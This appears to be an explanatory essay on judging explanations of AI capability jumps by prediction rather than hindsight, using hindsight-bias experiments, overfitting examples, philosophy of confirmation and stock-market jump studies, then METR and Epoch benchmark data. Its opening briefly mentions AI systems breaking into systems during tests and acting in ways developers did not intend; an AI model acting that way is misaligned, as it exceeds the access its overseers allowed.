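# Testing explanations of AI capability jumps, incidents and model behaviour by prediction

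## What separates a predictive explanation from an after-the-fact one

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model improves faster than its makers expected, breaks into a system during a test or gives strange answers, developers, journalists and researchers often offer explanations within days. Testing an explanation by prediction means working out what else should happen if it is right, then checking whether that happens.

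In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation organisation METR that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. One explanation is that AI systems may have begun to speed up the research behind their successors. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) thought a more ordinary explanation fitted just as well. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, and a backlog of ordinary human research and unused computing power took effect all at once. A third explanation is that the models may have improved mainly on the test text, which came from OpenAI's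 own code.

The OpenAI record is a candidate for a *capability jump*, a rise in measured AI ability larger than one would expect from the earlier trend. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted in a way its developer did not intend, in training, testing or use. Both attract *post hoc narratives*, explanations put together after the outcome is known and not tested on other cases. Stock market commentary is full of them, although most large price jumps have no identifiable news behind them. *Accommodation* means fitting an explanation to facts one already knows. A *predictive explanation* commits its author in advance to what will be found in cases that were not used to build it. Explanations are judged against the *baseline forecast*, the forecast one would make without the explanation, such as a continuation of the old trend. An explanation that does no better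 than the baseline has added nothing.

An after-the-fact explanation can be true. All the explanations of OpenAI's loss curve started as after-the-fact ones, because the people who proposed them had already seen the graph. However, they imply different things about future losses. If a backlog caused the drop, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI has sped up the research process, the loss should keep falling steeply. An explanation becomes predictive when someone writes down such a consequence, with a number and a date.

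### Hindsight

People who know how a story ended are poor judges of how it looked before the end, so even a sensible person can't be relied on to say afterwards which explanation was the most plausible all along. The classic evidence is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper. Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, with a different outcome for each group, so three of those groups read something false.

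One passage described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Each of the other three outcomes also got a higher estimate from students told that it had happened. A Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4%, and the two kinds of stalemate rose from 32.3% to 48.0% and from 12.3% to 27.0%. Each student's four estimates had to sum to 100%, but the four raised figures, each from a different group, sum to 171%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, and in all 24 comparisons students who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

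The reported outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated the relevance of the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 after reading of a British victory, 4.11 after reading of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 when given no result. An analyst who searches the record of an AI incident for warning signs is doing much the same exercise, and knowing the outcome affects which details seem relevant.

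Fischhoff pointed out that a higher estimate after learning the outcome need not be a mistake, because the outcome can teach a judge something real about how such events go. His follow-up experiments carry more weight because they asked people to set the outcome aside. When he asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. When 94 others tried to guess the answers of uninformed students, the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the 10.8-point gap in the original experiment. Hindsight also affects how people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events on the trips. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities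 than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists two failed replications of the 1975 study and one success. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore a known outcome, with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues, in a preregistered study in 2025, concluded that the original had low replicability. The exact effect sizes from 1975 therefore deserve little trust, though researchers have since found hindsight bias in many other laboratory and real-world settings. Warning people about the bias has little effect, which is a reason to use written forecasts rather than rely on people to correct for it.

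### Freedom to fit noise

Even an analyst with no hindsight bias can overfit an explanation. Measurements mix a real pattern with accidents, such as which questions a benchmark happened to include. Someone who adjusts an explanation until it matches every measurement has also matched the accidents, which won't repeat in new measurements. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation, which means fitting an explanation to known results, is a bad method only when it lacks a guard against overfitting.

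An invented example shows how bad it can get. Suppose a benchmark score truly rises by 10 points a year, and each yearly measurement is off by a point or two. After five measurements, one forecaster draws the straight line that fits them most closely. Another wants a perfect fit and draws a fourth-degree curve through all five. Such a fit is always possible because, as Fitelson and Sharber note in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem*, a polynomial curve of degree *n* − 1 passes through any *n* data points.

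| Year | True trend | Measured score | Straight line | Perfect-fit curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10.4 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 20.3 | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 30.2 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 40.1 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 51 | 50.0 | 51 |
| 6 | 60 | not yet | 59.9 | 111 |
| 7 | 70 | not yet | 69.8 | 284 |

The line doesn't pass through any of the measurements, but its forecasts are almost perfect. The curve passes through all of them, yet by year seven its forecast is four times too high. The measurement errors in this example alternate between too high and too low, which makes the curve's forecast worse, but the method would still be unreliable with more favourable errors. If the errors are independent and have a typical size *s*, the curve's forecast for year six typically misses the true trend by about 16*s*, compared with about 1*s* for the line.

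Too little freedom is also a fault. Murray and Onken (2019), in notes for a machine learning course at Edinburgh, fit curves of several degrees to some points and check them against held-out points. Their ninth-degree curve overfits, but their second-degree curve is too stiff to follow the pattern. Hitchcock and Sober's argument draws on a formula for striking the balance, the Akaike Information Criterion. In the form they use, a model's score is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version, minus the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Higher scores are better. In the example above, if the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the perfect curve gains about 2.4 over the line for its better fit and loses 3 for its three extra adjustable quantities. The line therefore scores higher, though only narrowly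 with just five points.

Verbal explanations have adjustable parts too, though people rarely count them. A commentator can choose which models belong on the graph, when the trend changed, and how long a cause takes to have an effect. In *dprkay's Shortform* (November 2026), another forum user, dprkay, had an AI model redraw a METR graph of Anthropic's capability scores in several ways, such as without trend lines, with only public models, or with only one family of models. The scores stayed the same, but different versions suited different hypotheses. dprkay favoured a sudden jump followed by a steeper slope, which matched the data quite well. But this hypothesis has more adjustable parts than a jump alone or a change of slope alone, so we should expect it to fit better whether or not it is true.

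Investigators can also choose among many candidate causes, because a laboratory changes dozens of things between one model and the next. If 20 irrelevant changes each have an independent 5% chance of coinciding with a jump, the chance that at least one does is 64%. An investigator who finds that one and stops looking will mistake a coincidence for the cause.

The number of adjustable parts in an explanation is an imperfect guide to how well it will predict. Some machine learning models fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) treats this "benign" overfitting as a puzzle only for those who expect simpler models to generalise better. So a complicated explanation may forecast well, and the way to find out is to test it on data that wasn't used to build it.

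### Does the date matter?

Many philosophers have held the stronger view that the same evidence confirms a theory more if people discover it after the theory appears than if they already knew it. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, calls this the predictivist thesis and lists Leibniz, Whewell and Popper among its supporters. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate the intuition with a scientist who secretly collects some evidence, shapes her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" it. Most people feel that she has cheated, and it is hard to see what she would gain by lying if prediction earned no extra credit.

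John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, whether a theory fits a fact depends on what the theory implies and what the fact is, regardless of which came first. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sets out Keynes's explanation of why prediction seems to matter. People who propose a hypothesis before the data usually have some independent reason for it. When the data then agree, the hypothesis has two supports, and onlookers wrongly attribute the support from the earlier reason to the timing.

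Everyday cases support Keynes's view. Douglas and Magnus repeat an example from Hitchcock and Sober, in which Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She based her hypothesis entirely on the measurement, and that is no reason to object to it.

A famous case from physics also suggests that old evidence can support a new theory. The point at which Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun drifts slowly. The pull of the other planets explained most of the drift but left about 45 ± 5 arcseconds a century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had known of this gap for more than half a century when Einstein showed in November 1915 that general relativity accounts for 43 arcseconds a century. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* recounts that this success brought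 the theory considerable prominence before astronomers used the 1919 eclipse to test its prediction about the bending of starlight. If old evidence deserved no weight, it would have been a mistake to count this success in the theory's favour.

Einstein's explanation of Mercury's perihelion motion was not an after-the-fact one, even though he knew the number it had to match. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes an earlier attempt in 1913, when Einstein and his friend Michele Besso applied a draft version of general relativity to Mercury and got only 18 arcseconds. They looked for other effects that might supply the missing 25 or so, but the effect of the Sun's rotation was much too small and in the wrong direction. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) adds that Besso ran the same kind of calculation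 on a rival theory by Gunnar Nordström, which could not give the right value either. Astronomers and physicists had fixed all the inputs on other grounds, including the mass of the Sun, constants of nature, and the size and shape of the orbit, so knowing the answer did not help Einstein and Besso get it.

Philosophers now commonly describe the difference in terms of design. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, counts a hypothesis as predicting some data if it fits them without having been designed to, regardless of which came first. On that definition, general relativity predicted Mercury's orbit. Mercury did have some influence on which equations survived, because Einstein later listed the result of 18 arcseconds per century among his reasons for abandoning the draft theory. But this matters less because the finished theory had no adjustable parameter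 that could be set to produce 43.

The two camps can be reconciled, then, by considering how much freedom the explainer had to adjust the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes two thought experiments that separate this freedom from timing. In Maher's version, one person predicts 100 coin flips in advance and gets the first 99 right. Another watches the 99 flips, recites them and guesses the hundredth. The forecaster's hundredth call deserves far more trust, because 99 correct guesses are so unlikely by luck that the forecaster probably has a method. In Marc Lange's version, the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The spectator's guess about flip 100 now looks as good as the forecaster's, even though the forecaster still made the predictions first, because a rule of strict alternation leaves the spectator nothing to choose, whereas a list of 99 random-looking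 results could be anything.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall denies that it matters whether a theory or its evidence came first. He points out that many theories consist of a core claim plus some quantities that the core leaves open, which can be adjusted to fit the evidence. Evidence used to set one of these quantities supports the finished version only if there is separate reason to believe the core. For example, the claim that AI has sped up AI research leaves open how large the effect is and how long it takes to show. A commentator who sets the delay so that the effect begins in February 2026, where METR's fitted line bends, cannot then offer the bend as evidence that the effect exists. That evidence would have to come from another measurement, or from next year's data with the delay unchanged.

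The date of a forecast still matters in practice, because outsiders can almost never inspect an explanation of an AI event and count every choice that went into it. If they could, knowing whether the explanation or the data came first would add little. Since they can't, a dated forecast is good evidence that the author did not adjust the explanation to fit the result. Dellsén notes that after-the-fact explanations have an advantage too, because people who fit a hypothesis to existing data cannot have faked or distorted those data to suit it. This matters when a company both makes a forecast about its models and publishes the measurements that decide it, since the company could distort the measurements to match the forecast.

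### How far evidence favours one explanation over another

Freedom to adjust has a price that one can calculate. The tool is the likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)

Here P(E | H₁) is the probability of seeing evidence E if explanation H₁ is true, and P(E | H₂) is the probability of seeing it if the rival explanation H₂ is true. If the first probability is five times the second, the evidence multiplies the odds of H₁ against H₂ by five. If they are equal, the evidence is useless for choosing between the explanations, even if both explain it well. The bend in OpenAI's loss curve is therefore close to useless for choosing between a research backlog and AI-assisted research if both made a bend of about that size equally likely.

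Suppose one account would have fitted any of ten outcomes equally well, so it gives each a probability of one in ten. A stricter account allows only two of those outcomes and gives each a probability of one in two. If one of those two occurs, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in favour of the stricter account, but any other outcome refutes it. The flexible account is compatible with all ten outcomes but gains little support from any of them, which was roughly Popper's complaint about psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history.

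The calculation only works on explanations as they stood before the outcome. Someone who first adjusts the flexible account to fit the result and then asks how probable it made that result will get an answer near 100%, which hides the penalty for flexibility. Fischhoff used a ratio of this kind to measure hindsight. Among students judging the same passage, hearing that an outcome had occurred multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.96 on average. A favourite explanation can gain that much merely because its listeners know how things turned out, so an argument from retrospective plausibility needs to be worth well over a factor of two before it deserves attention.

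A likelihood ratio also compares only the explanations that someone has proposed. A bad explanation can beat a worse one by a wide margin, so the comparison should always include the baseline forecast. A single result is seldom conclusive, but forecasters have numerical scoring rules for adding up performance over many forecasts.

A long run of good forecasts does not show that anyone has found a cause. A falling barometer predicts storms but does not cause them. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists it among the false theories that philosophers credit with impressive novel predictions. Someone who extends the steep part of OpenAI's loss curve with a ruler may forecast the next model very well without knowing why the curve is steep. Someone who attributes the steepness to AI-assisted research would draw nearly the same line and might take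 its success as proof. Testing that explanation requires an experiment that removes AI assistance from some of the research, keeps everything else the same, and measures whether progress slows.

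## What stock market studies show about explaining jumps after the event

Economists can't rerun a day of stock trading with one piece of news removed, so those who study sudden price moves have mostly worked from records of prices and news reports. These records are good because both prices and news items carry time stamps, and there are enough jumps to count. In the textbook theory, a share is worth the profits investors expect from the company, discounted for delay and risk, so a large price move should follow news about one of those things. Economists have been testing this since the 1970s, and their estimates of how many jumps have news behind them range from about 1% to about 90%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a jump and as news.

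### Looking for the news

In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) first took seven monthly economic series, including dividends, industrial production, interest rates and inflation, and forecast each month's value from earlier months. They counted the forecast errors as news. From 1926 to 1985, this news explained about a fifth of the variance in monthly returns on US stocks. (Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, so big moves dominate it.) Including figures for the next two months, in case investors had anticipated them, raised the share to between 29% and 39%. That may overstate how much the news explained, because a falling market can itself slow the economy a month later.

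Economic statistics leave out wars and elections, so Cutler and colleagues picked 49 events from an almanac's chronology for 1941 to 1987. They kept only events that led the *New York Times* and that its business section described as affecting investors. The market moved by 1.46% on average on those days, compared with 0.56% across the whole period. It fell 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but barely moved after the killing of US marines in Lebanon in 1983. Even though the selection favoured events with large effects, such days are too rare to explain much of the variance in returns that economic statistics leave unexplained.

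Cutler and colleagues then worked backwards, starting with the 50 largest daily moves since 1946 and looking at the explanation the *New York Times* gave for each. A few had an obvious cause, such as the outbreak of the Korean War, but others had none. When the market fell 6.73% on 3 September 1946, the *Times* reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". It attributed one rise in 1962 mainly to the length and depth of the fall before it. It blamed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the market lost a fifth of its value in a day, on worry about the dollar and the trade deficit. Cutler and colleagues judged that on most of the 50 days the news the press cited was not especially important. They had no fixed rule for importance, so this part of their evidence depends on their own reading of old newspapers.

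A day is also long enough that plenty of news will fall on the same day as a jump by chance. In *Stock price jumps*, Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008) looked at single minutes instead. They counted a jump whenever a stock's price moved in one minute by more than four times its average one-minute move over two hours. They counted as news any item on the Dow Jones feed with the company's name in the headline, after removing repeats and automated items. For about 160 US stocks over 149 trading days, they found 177,674 jumps and 6,443 news items. Even if every news item had caused a separate jump, more than 96% of the jumps would have had no news. That figure depends on the threshold. Requiring a move of eight times the average cuts the number of jumps to about a tenth, and the same calculation then leaves at least about 64% without news.

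Some of the unexplained jumps could have come from news about the whole economy, which a feed of company news would miss. Joulin and colleagues therefore treated any minute in which about a tenth of the stocks jumped together as a minute with economic news. These minutes covered 13% of all the jumps, but they would have covered about 10% because of how they were defined. Allowing a five-minute window raised the share to 20%, an increase that chance alone would also have produced. Anyone who matches causes to events needs to check how many matches would occur by chance, since a wider window tends to produce more of them.

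Joulin and colleagues suspected that most jumps start inside the market. The buy and sell orders waiting on an exchange at any moment amount to a tiny fraction of a company's value. An ordinary run of trades can use them up, and the price then jumps to that of the next order. In 2008 this was a conjecture, but it could be tested. If jumps without news come from traders reacting to one another, the disturbance should build up beforehand, whereas unexpected news should come when the market is calm. Researchers had already seen that contrast in Amazon book sales and YouTube views.

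Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, found the same pattern in share prices. They used five years of minute-by-minute data on 300 New York stocks. They defined a jump as a one-minute move more than about 4.4 times the stock's recent typical variation, adjusted for the time of day, and counted jumps close together as one cluster. They classed a cluster as news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after a burst of Bloomberg stories naming the company in their headlines. Volatility (the typical size of price moves) began to climb as much as 75 minutes before no-news clusters. It hardly rose before news-related clusters, and it settled down faster after them.

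They then tried to tell news-related clusters from no-news clusters by the pattern of volatility alone. For each cluster they measured how sharply volatility rose, how quickly it faded and how lopsided the pattern was. They fitted a classification rule to 80% of the clusters, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. Given one unseen cluster of each kind, the rule correctly picked the news-related one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the "no news" label predicts something about price data that played no part in assigning it. The rule uses data from the minutes after a jump as well as those before it, so it can't predict when a jump will happen.

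Only 1,073 of the 106,680 clusters in the final sample (1%) were related to news. This is a low estimate of the role of news in general, because the study excluded events that moved more than 30 of the 300 stocks together, to avoid confusing company news with economic news. It also covered only trading hours, while companies publish most of their important news when the market is closed.

### From cause to jump, and from jump to cause

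Aït-Sahalia, Li and Li (2024), in *So Many Jumps, So Few News*, compared price jumps with machine-readable Thomson Reuters news releases about companies, industries and the economy. They found that most relevant news items quickly led to a price jump, but that the vast majority of jumps had no identifiable public news. These results may look contradictory, but the first is a proportion of news items and the second is a proportion of jumps.

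Both results can hold because jumps are much more common than important news. Suppose there are 100 relevant news items, 80 of which cause one jump each, and 1,000 jumps in all.

- From cause to jump: 80 ÷ 100 = 80% of news items cause a jump.
- From jump to cause: 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% of jumps have news behind them.

The share of jumps that follow news equals the share of news items followed by a jump, multiplied by the ratio of news items to jumps, which here is one to ten. A commentator who blames news for a jump picked at random will therefore be wrong 92% of the time, although having watched prices leap after 80 announcements may make the commentator feel sure that news explains jumps. A two-way test reports both rates because neither can be worked out from the other without knowing how many causes and jumps there were.

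Joulin and colleagues got a different answer when they started from news and looked for jumps. In the two minutes after a news item, the chance of a jump was only about twice its normal level, so most news did not set off a jump. This is probably because they counted almost any item with the company's name in the headline, whereas the 2024 result is about relevant news. Researchers have to decide which news is relevant before they look at prices, because if they use price moves to decide, relevant news will always appear to move prices.

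The St. Louis Fed's *What Causes “Jumps” in Stock Prices?* (2025) reports both how often announcements came with jumps and how often jumps came near announcements. Economists found 638 jumps between January 2007 and April 2020 in a fund that tracks the Dow Jones index of large US companies, and checked which came within 30 minutes of any of 52 types of economic announcement. The most important type was the interest rate decision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Of 114 such decisions, 66 (58%) came with at least one jump. Some came with several, so 140 jumps fell near a decision, but that is only 22% of all jumps. The nine types of announcement with five or more jumps each account for at most 221 jumps (35%) in total. The true figure may be lower because a jump near two types of announcement can be counted twice.

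Some of these matches are probably coincidences. The 13 years contain roughly 43,000 half-hours of trading, so if the jumps had been spread evenly, about 1.5% of half-hours would contain one. A weekly survey of consumer confidence came out 686 times and had 12 matching jumps, a rate of 1.7%, which is about what would be expected if the survey had no effect on the market. The Fed's 58% is nearly 40 times the chance rate. Timing also can't show which of two simultaneous announcements caused a jump. A survey of manufacturers had 15 matching jumps and official figures on construction had 14, but the two usually come out at the same moment, so the same jumps may have been counted for both.

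The St. Louis Fed's economists also linked the many jumps in the third quarter of 2017 to tension over North Korea's nuclear weapons, citing a newspaper article from that August. They may be right, but they didn't count how many equally tense quarters passed without extra jumps, so this explanation has been tested much less than the one about interest rates.

### What the newspapers get right

*What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest case for after-the-fact explanations. It examined 8,049 daily jumps in 19 national stock markets. For the United States, a jump was any day on which the whole market rose or fell by at least 2.5%, which gave 1,179 jumps between 1900 and 2023. More than 45 trained readers went through the next day's newspapers and sorted each journalist's explanation into one of 17 categories, such as corporate earnings, monetary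 policy or "unknown". Only 17% of the US jumps had no identifiable reason, and that share fell from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years.

This could partly reflect journalists' skill at finding reasons, since they seldom have to leave a story unexplained. On 26 December 2018 the US market rose by 5%. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that traders "were left scratching their heads", the *New York Times* credited strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* gave three explanations, including a planned visit by US officials to China.

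Baker and colleagues also ran what was in effect a placebo test. They read journalists' accounts of a small random sample of days without jumps, when there was nothing special to explain. Journalists still gave an explanation in 57% of those accounts, compared with about 90% for jumps between 1945 and 2019. An explanation was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely for a jump as for an ordinary day, so the existence of an explanation is weak evidence that something unusual caused the move. Ordinary days have causes too, and some of those explanations may have been correct.

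The content of the explanations holds up better. Journalists attributed jumps to monetary policy far more often on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after than on other days, but they did not do so more often after elections or statistical releases. When an explanation implied that certain industries should have moved more than the rest of the market, they generally had. Markets were also calmer after jumps that journalists attributed to monetary policy than after other jumps. The difference in volatility over the next ten trading days was 78% of the normal level, even after Baker and colleagues controlled for the jump's size and direction and for earlier volatility. The journalists' explanations therefore contained information that a baseline forecast from past prices lacked.

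The evidence on clarity is weaker. Baker and colleagues gave each jump a clarity score based on whether journalists named a cause, how confident they sounded, how easy the articles were to classify and how far the readings agreed. Volatility was higher after jumps with low scores, but it was already higher before them. Once the researchers allowed for this, the link between clarity and later volatility shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The returns of individual companies also differed more from one another after unclear jumps, and this link remained after the same kind of adjustment, though it was much smaller. These relationships all come from models fitted to the full historical record, so they still need testing on later jumps.

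Xiao, Yin and Zhao (2020), in *Jumps, News, and Subsequent Return Dynamics*, got a similar result with shorter price moves. In funds that track broad US stock indexes, 43% of jumps were related to economic news. The other 57% tended to reverse, as one would expect if they had little to do with what companies were worth.

Researchers can also explain a larger share of price movements when they have better records of news. *Information, trading, and volatility* (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) used software to pick out the stories with real information about a company. These stories accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours, which helps to explain why studies confined to trading hours find that news explains so little. *News as sources of jumps in stock returns* (Jeon, McCurdy and Zhao, 2022) analysed 21 million articles about more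 than 9,000 companies and found that jumps were significantly related to the amount and content of news.

For *What Moves Markets?*, Kerssenfischer and Schmeling (2022) built a large database of precisely timed scheduled and unscheduled events. About half of all stock and bond price movements in the United States and the euro area since 2002 fell in narrow windows around these events. *What moves markets*, a SUERF policy brief on the same work, reports how this share grew as more events were included. Unscheduled events covered 11–16% of movements, adding the 20 most important regular data releases raised this to 25–38%, and adding the other important releases raised it to 41–53%. Earlier researchers evidently missed a lot of news. But each added event also adds a window, which can only increase the share, so the share needs to be compared with what equally long windows at random times would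 catch.

| Study | What had to be explained | What counted as news | Share linked to news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and colleagues | Monthly US market returns | Surprises in seven economic series | About a fifth to a third of variance |
| Joulin and colleagues | One-minute moves in single stocks, over 4 times average | Dow Jones headlines naming the company | Under 4% of jumps |
| Marcaccioli and colleagues | One-minute moves in single stocks, excluding market-wide events | Bloomberg headlines naming the company | 1% of jump clusters |
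| St. Louis Fed | Jumps in a Dow Jones index fund | Nine types of economic announcement | At most 35% of jumps |
| Xiao and colleagues | Jumps in broad US index funds | Economic news | 43% of jumps |
| Kerssenfischer and Schmeling | All stock and bond movements | Scheduled and unscheduled events | About half of movements |
| Baker and colleagues | Daily US market moves of at least 2.5% | Any reason in the next day's papers | 83% of jumps |

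The common claim that most price jumps have no news behind them is well supported for sudden moves within the trading day, especially in single stocks. It doesn't hold for days when a whole national market moves by several per cent, at least if one accepts the reasons newspapers gave for those moves.

### Does having a theory help?

A pattern ought to be more trustworthy when a theory explains why it happens than when it was simply found by searching through data. Researchers can test this directly in finance, because academics have published hundreds of *predictors*, which are company features associated with higher or lower returns later on. For example, companies that issue a lot of new shares have tended to do worse. To measure a predictor's strength, researchers rank companies by it and calculate the average profit they would have made by buying the shares at one end of the ranking and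 betting against those at the other.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022, still under revision in December 2025), Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann compared published predictors of stock returns with ones nobody had thought about. They mechanically combined 242 items of company data, nearly all from annual accounts, into about 29,000 ratios. For each published predictor, they kept the ratios whose average profit, over the same years as the original research, was more than twice its standard error, a common rough test for ruling out luck. About 6,000 ratios passed each time. They then compared how the two groups performed in the years after the original data ended.

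After the original period, the peer-reviewed predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ratios kept 51%. For predictors that had earned 1% a month, that is a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. Data mining also found the same themes as the academics had, such as investment, share issues and growth in inventories. Data ending in 1980 would have been enough to find them, decades before some of the papers appeared.

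The kind of theory made little difference either. Chen and colleagues sorted 173 published predictors by the explanation their discoverers had given. The discoverers attributed 34 to risk, meaning that investors demand higher returns for holding riskier shares, and 105 to mispricing, meaning that investors make mistakes. The other 34 had no firm explanation. The risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their returns after the original period, compared with 43% for the rest, although economists have often hoped that patterns grounded in risk would last longest. With so few risk-based predictors, the gap is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that risk theories make forecasts worse. The data do rule out that risk theories stopped the decline. The predictors without a firm explanation did slightly better than the mined ratios.

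Some patterns that fit past data fail later. As a check, Chen and colleagues also searched 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, such as buying every company whose symbol starts with A and betting against every company whose symbol starts with B. Some of these passed the same statistical test on past data, but their average return afterwards was about zero. Accounting data contain real information about companies and ticker letters don't, and researchers could see the difference in later returns without a theory of either.

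The result applies to theory as finance researchers practised it in papers published between 1973 and 2016. A researcher who found a pattern first could explain it by either risk or mispricing, and it is no surprise if explanations chosen that freely didn't improve the forecast.

Predictors can also fade because investors learn about them and trade on them, so a correct explanation of a market pattern can fail later tests. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors. Compared with the years covered by the original research, returns were 26% lower in later years before publication and 58% lower after publication. Overfitting can explain at most the first drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it, which moved prices until much of the profit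 had gone.

### What carries over to AI

The two-way test can also be applied to AI capability jumps. If someone says that a jump came from an unusually large training run, an analyst can count how many jumps followed such a run, and then how many such runs led to a jump. The second count requires a list of the large runs that produced nothing special. People write far less about those runs, so an analyst who works from news coverage will tend to overrate the cause. Before counting, the analyst also has to decide what size of improvement is a jump, what size of run is unusual and how long the effect may take.

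The newspaper placebo can also be applied to AI releases with little effort. Researchers can give commentators, or an AI model that writes explanations, the results of several model releases without revealing which were surprising and which landed exactly on the old trend. If they explain the ordinary releases as readily and confidently as the surprising ones, their confidence about a real jump is weak evidence that their explanation is right.

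The most obvious weakness in the comparison with markets is the amount of data. Joulin and colleagues had over 177,000 jumps, while analysts of AI have a handful, such as the accelerations of 2025 and 2026. For the Federal Reserve's 66 hits in 114 announcements, the standard 95% interval for the true rate is about 49% to 67%. For four hits in six, it would be 30% to 90%, even if the six cases were independent, which is doubtful when developers copy one another's methods and buy the same chips. With so few cases, counting can show that an explanation fails most of the time, but not that it is reliable. However, unlike economists studying the crash of 1987, AI developers can test a supposed cause by training a model again without it.

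Secrecy matters even more. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues, quoted in Rinesi's *quick link what moves the movers*, argue that private information is unlikely to explain most of the jumps without news. A company is unlikely to generate important secrets as often as its share price jumps, and a trader who had one would normally buy or sell slowly to avoid revealing it. Neither point applies to AI, because a developer changes its data, training methods and software all the time, knows about the changes when outsiders don't, and has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

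Failing to find a public cause for a jump is only weak evidence that the jump was noise. Suppose developers announce one in five of the changes that cause jumps. Ignoring coincidental announcements, an outsider will find no announcement 80% of the time if a specific change caused the jump, and 100% of the time if the jump was only measurement noise. The likelihood ratio is 1.25 to 1 in favour of noise, which should barely change anyone's opinion. The outsider should conclude that the cause is unknown and use the measurements themselves to judge whether the jump was real.

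## Checking that there was a jump to explain

People usually notice a capability jump as a high point or a bend on a graph, but either can appear without any change in the AI. Measurements have random errors, analysts choose which models and tests to plot, and the tests contain mistakes. People explain false jumps just as readily as real ones, so the first step is to rule out these causes.

Two measures of ability matter most here. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. METR's *time horizon* measures the length of the software tasks a model can do. A model with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

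### Noise and selection

Noise often looks like one model far above the trend line while models released around the same time stay on it. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Such estimates are commonly uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Since 2023 the longest time horizons have doubled about every 131 days, so a model exactly on trend can easily look four months ahead or behind.

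A few tasks can also produce much of a high score. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR (2026) left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time on four of these, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Even so, a few tasks had added almost five hours to a measure that people read as general ability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd is wary of a striking result on agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps by itself, because it is only one data point.

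Selection is harder to see because the graph looks normal. Trend lines often include only models that set a record, and a model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raised its score. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which took the ECI record in June 2026, runs from 159 to 166, so the typical error is about 2 points. If ten equally able models had independent errors of that size, the top score among them would be about 3 points too high on average, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

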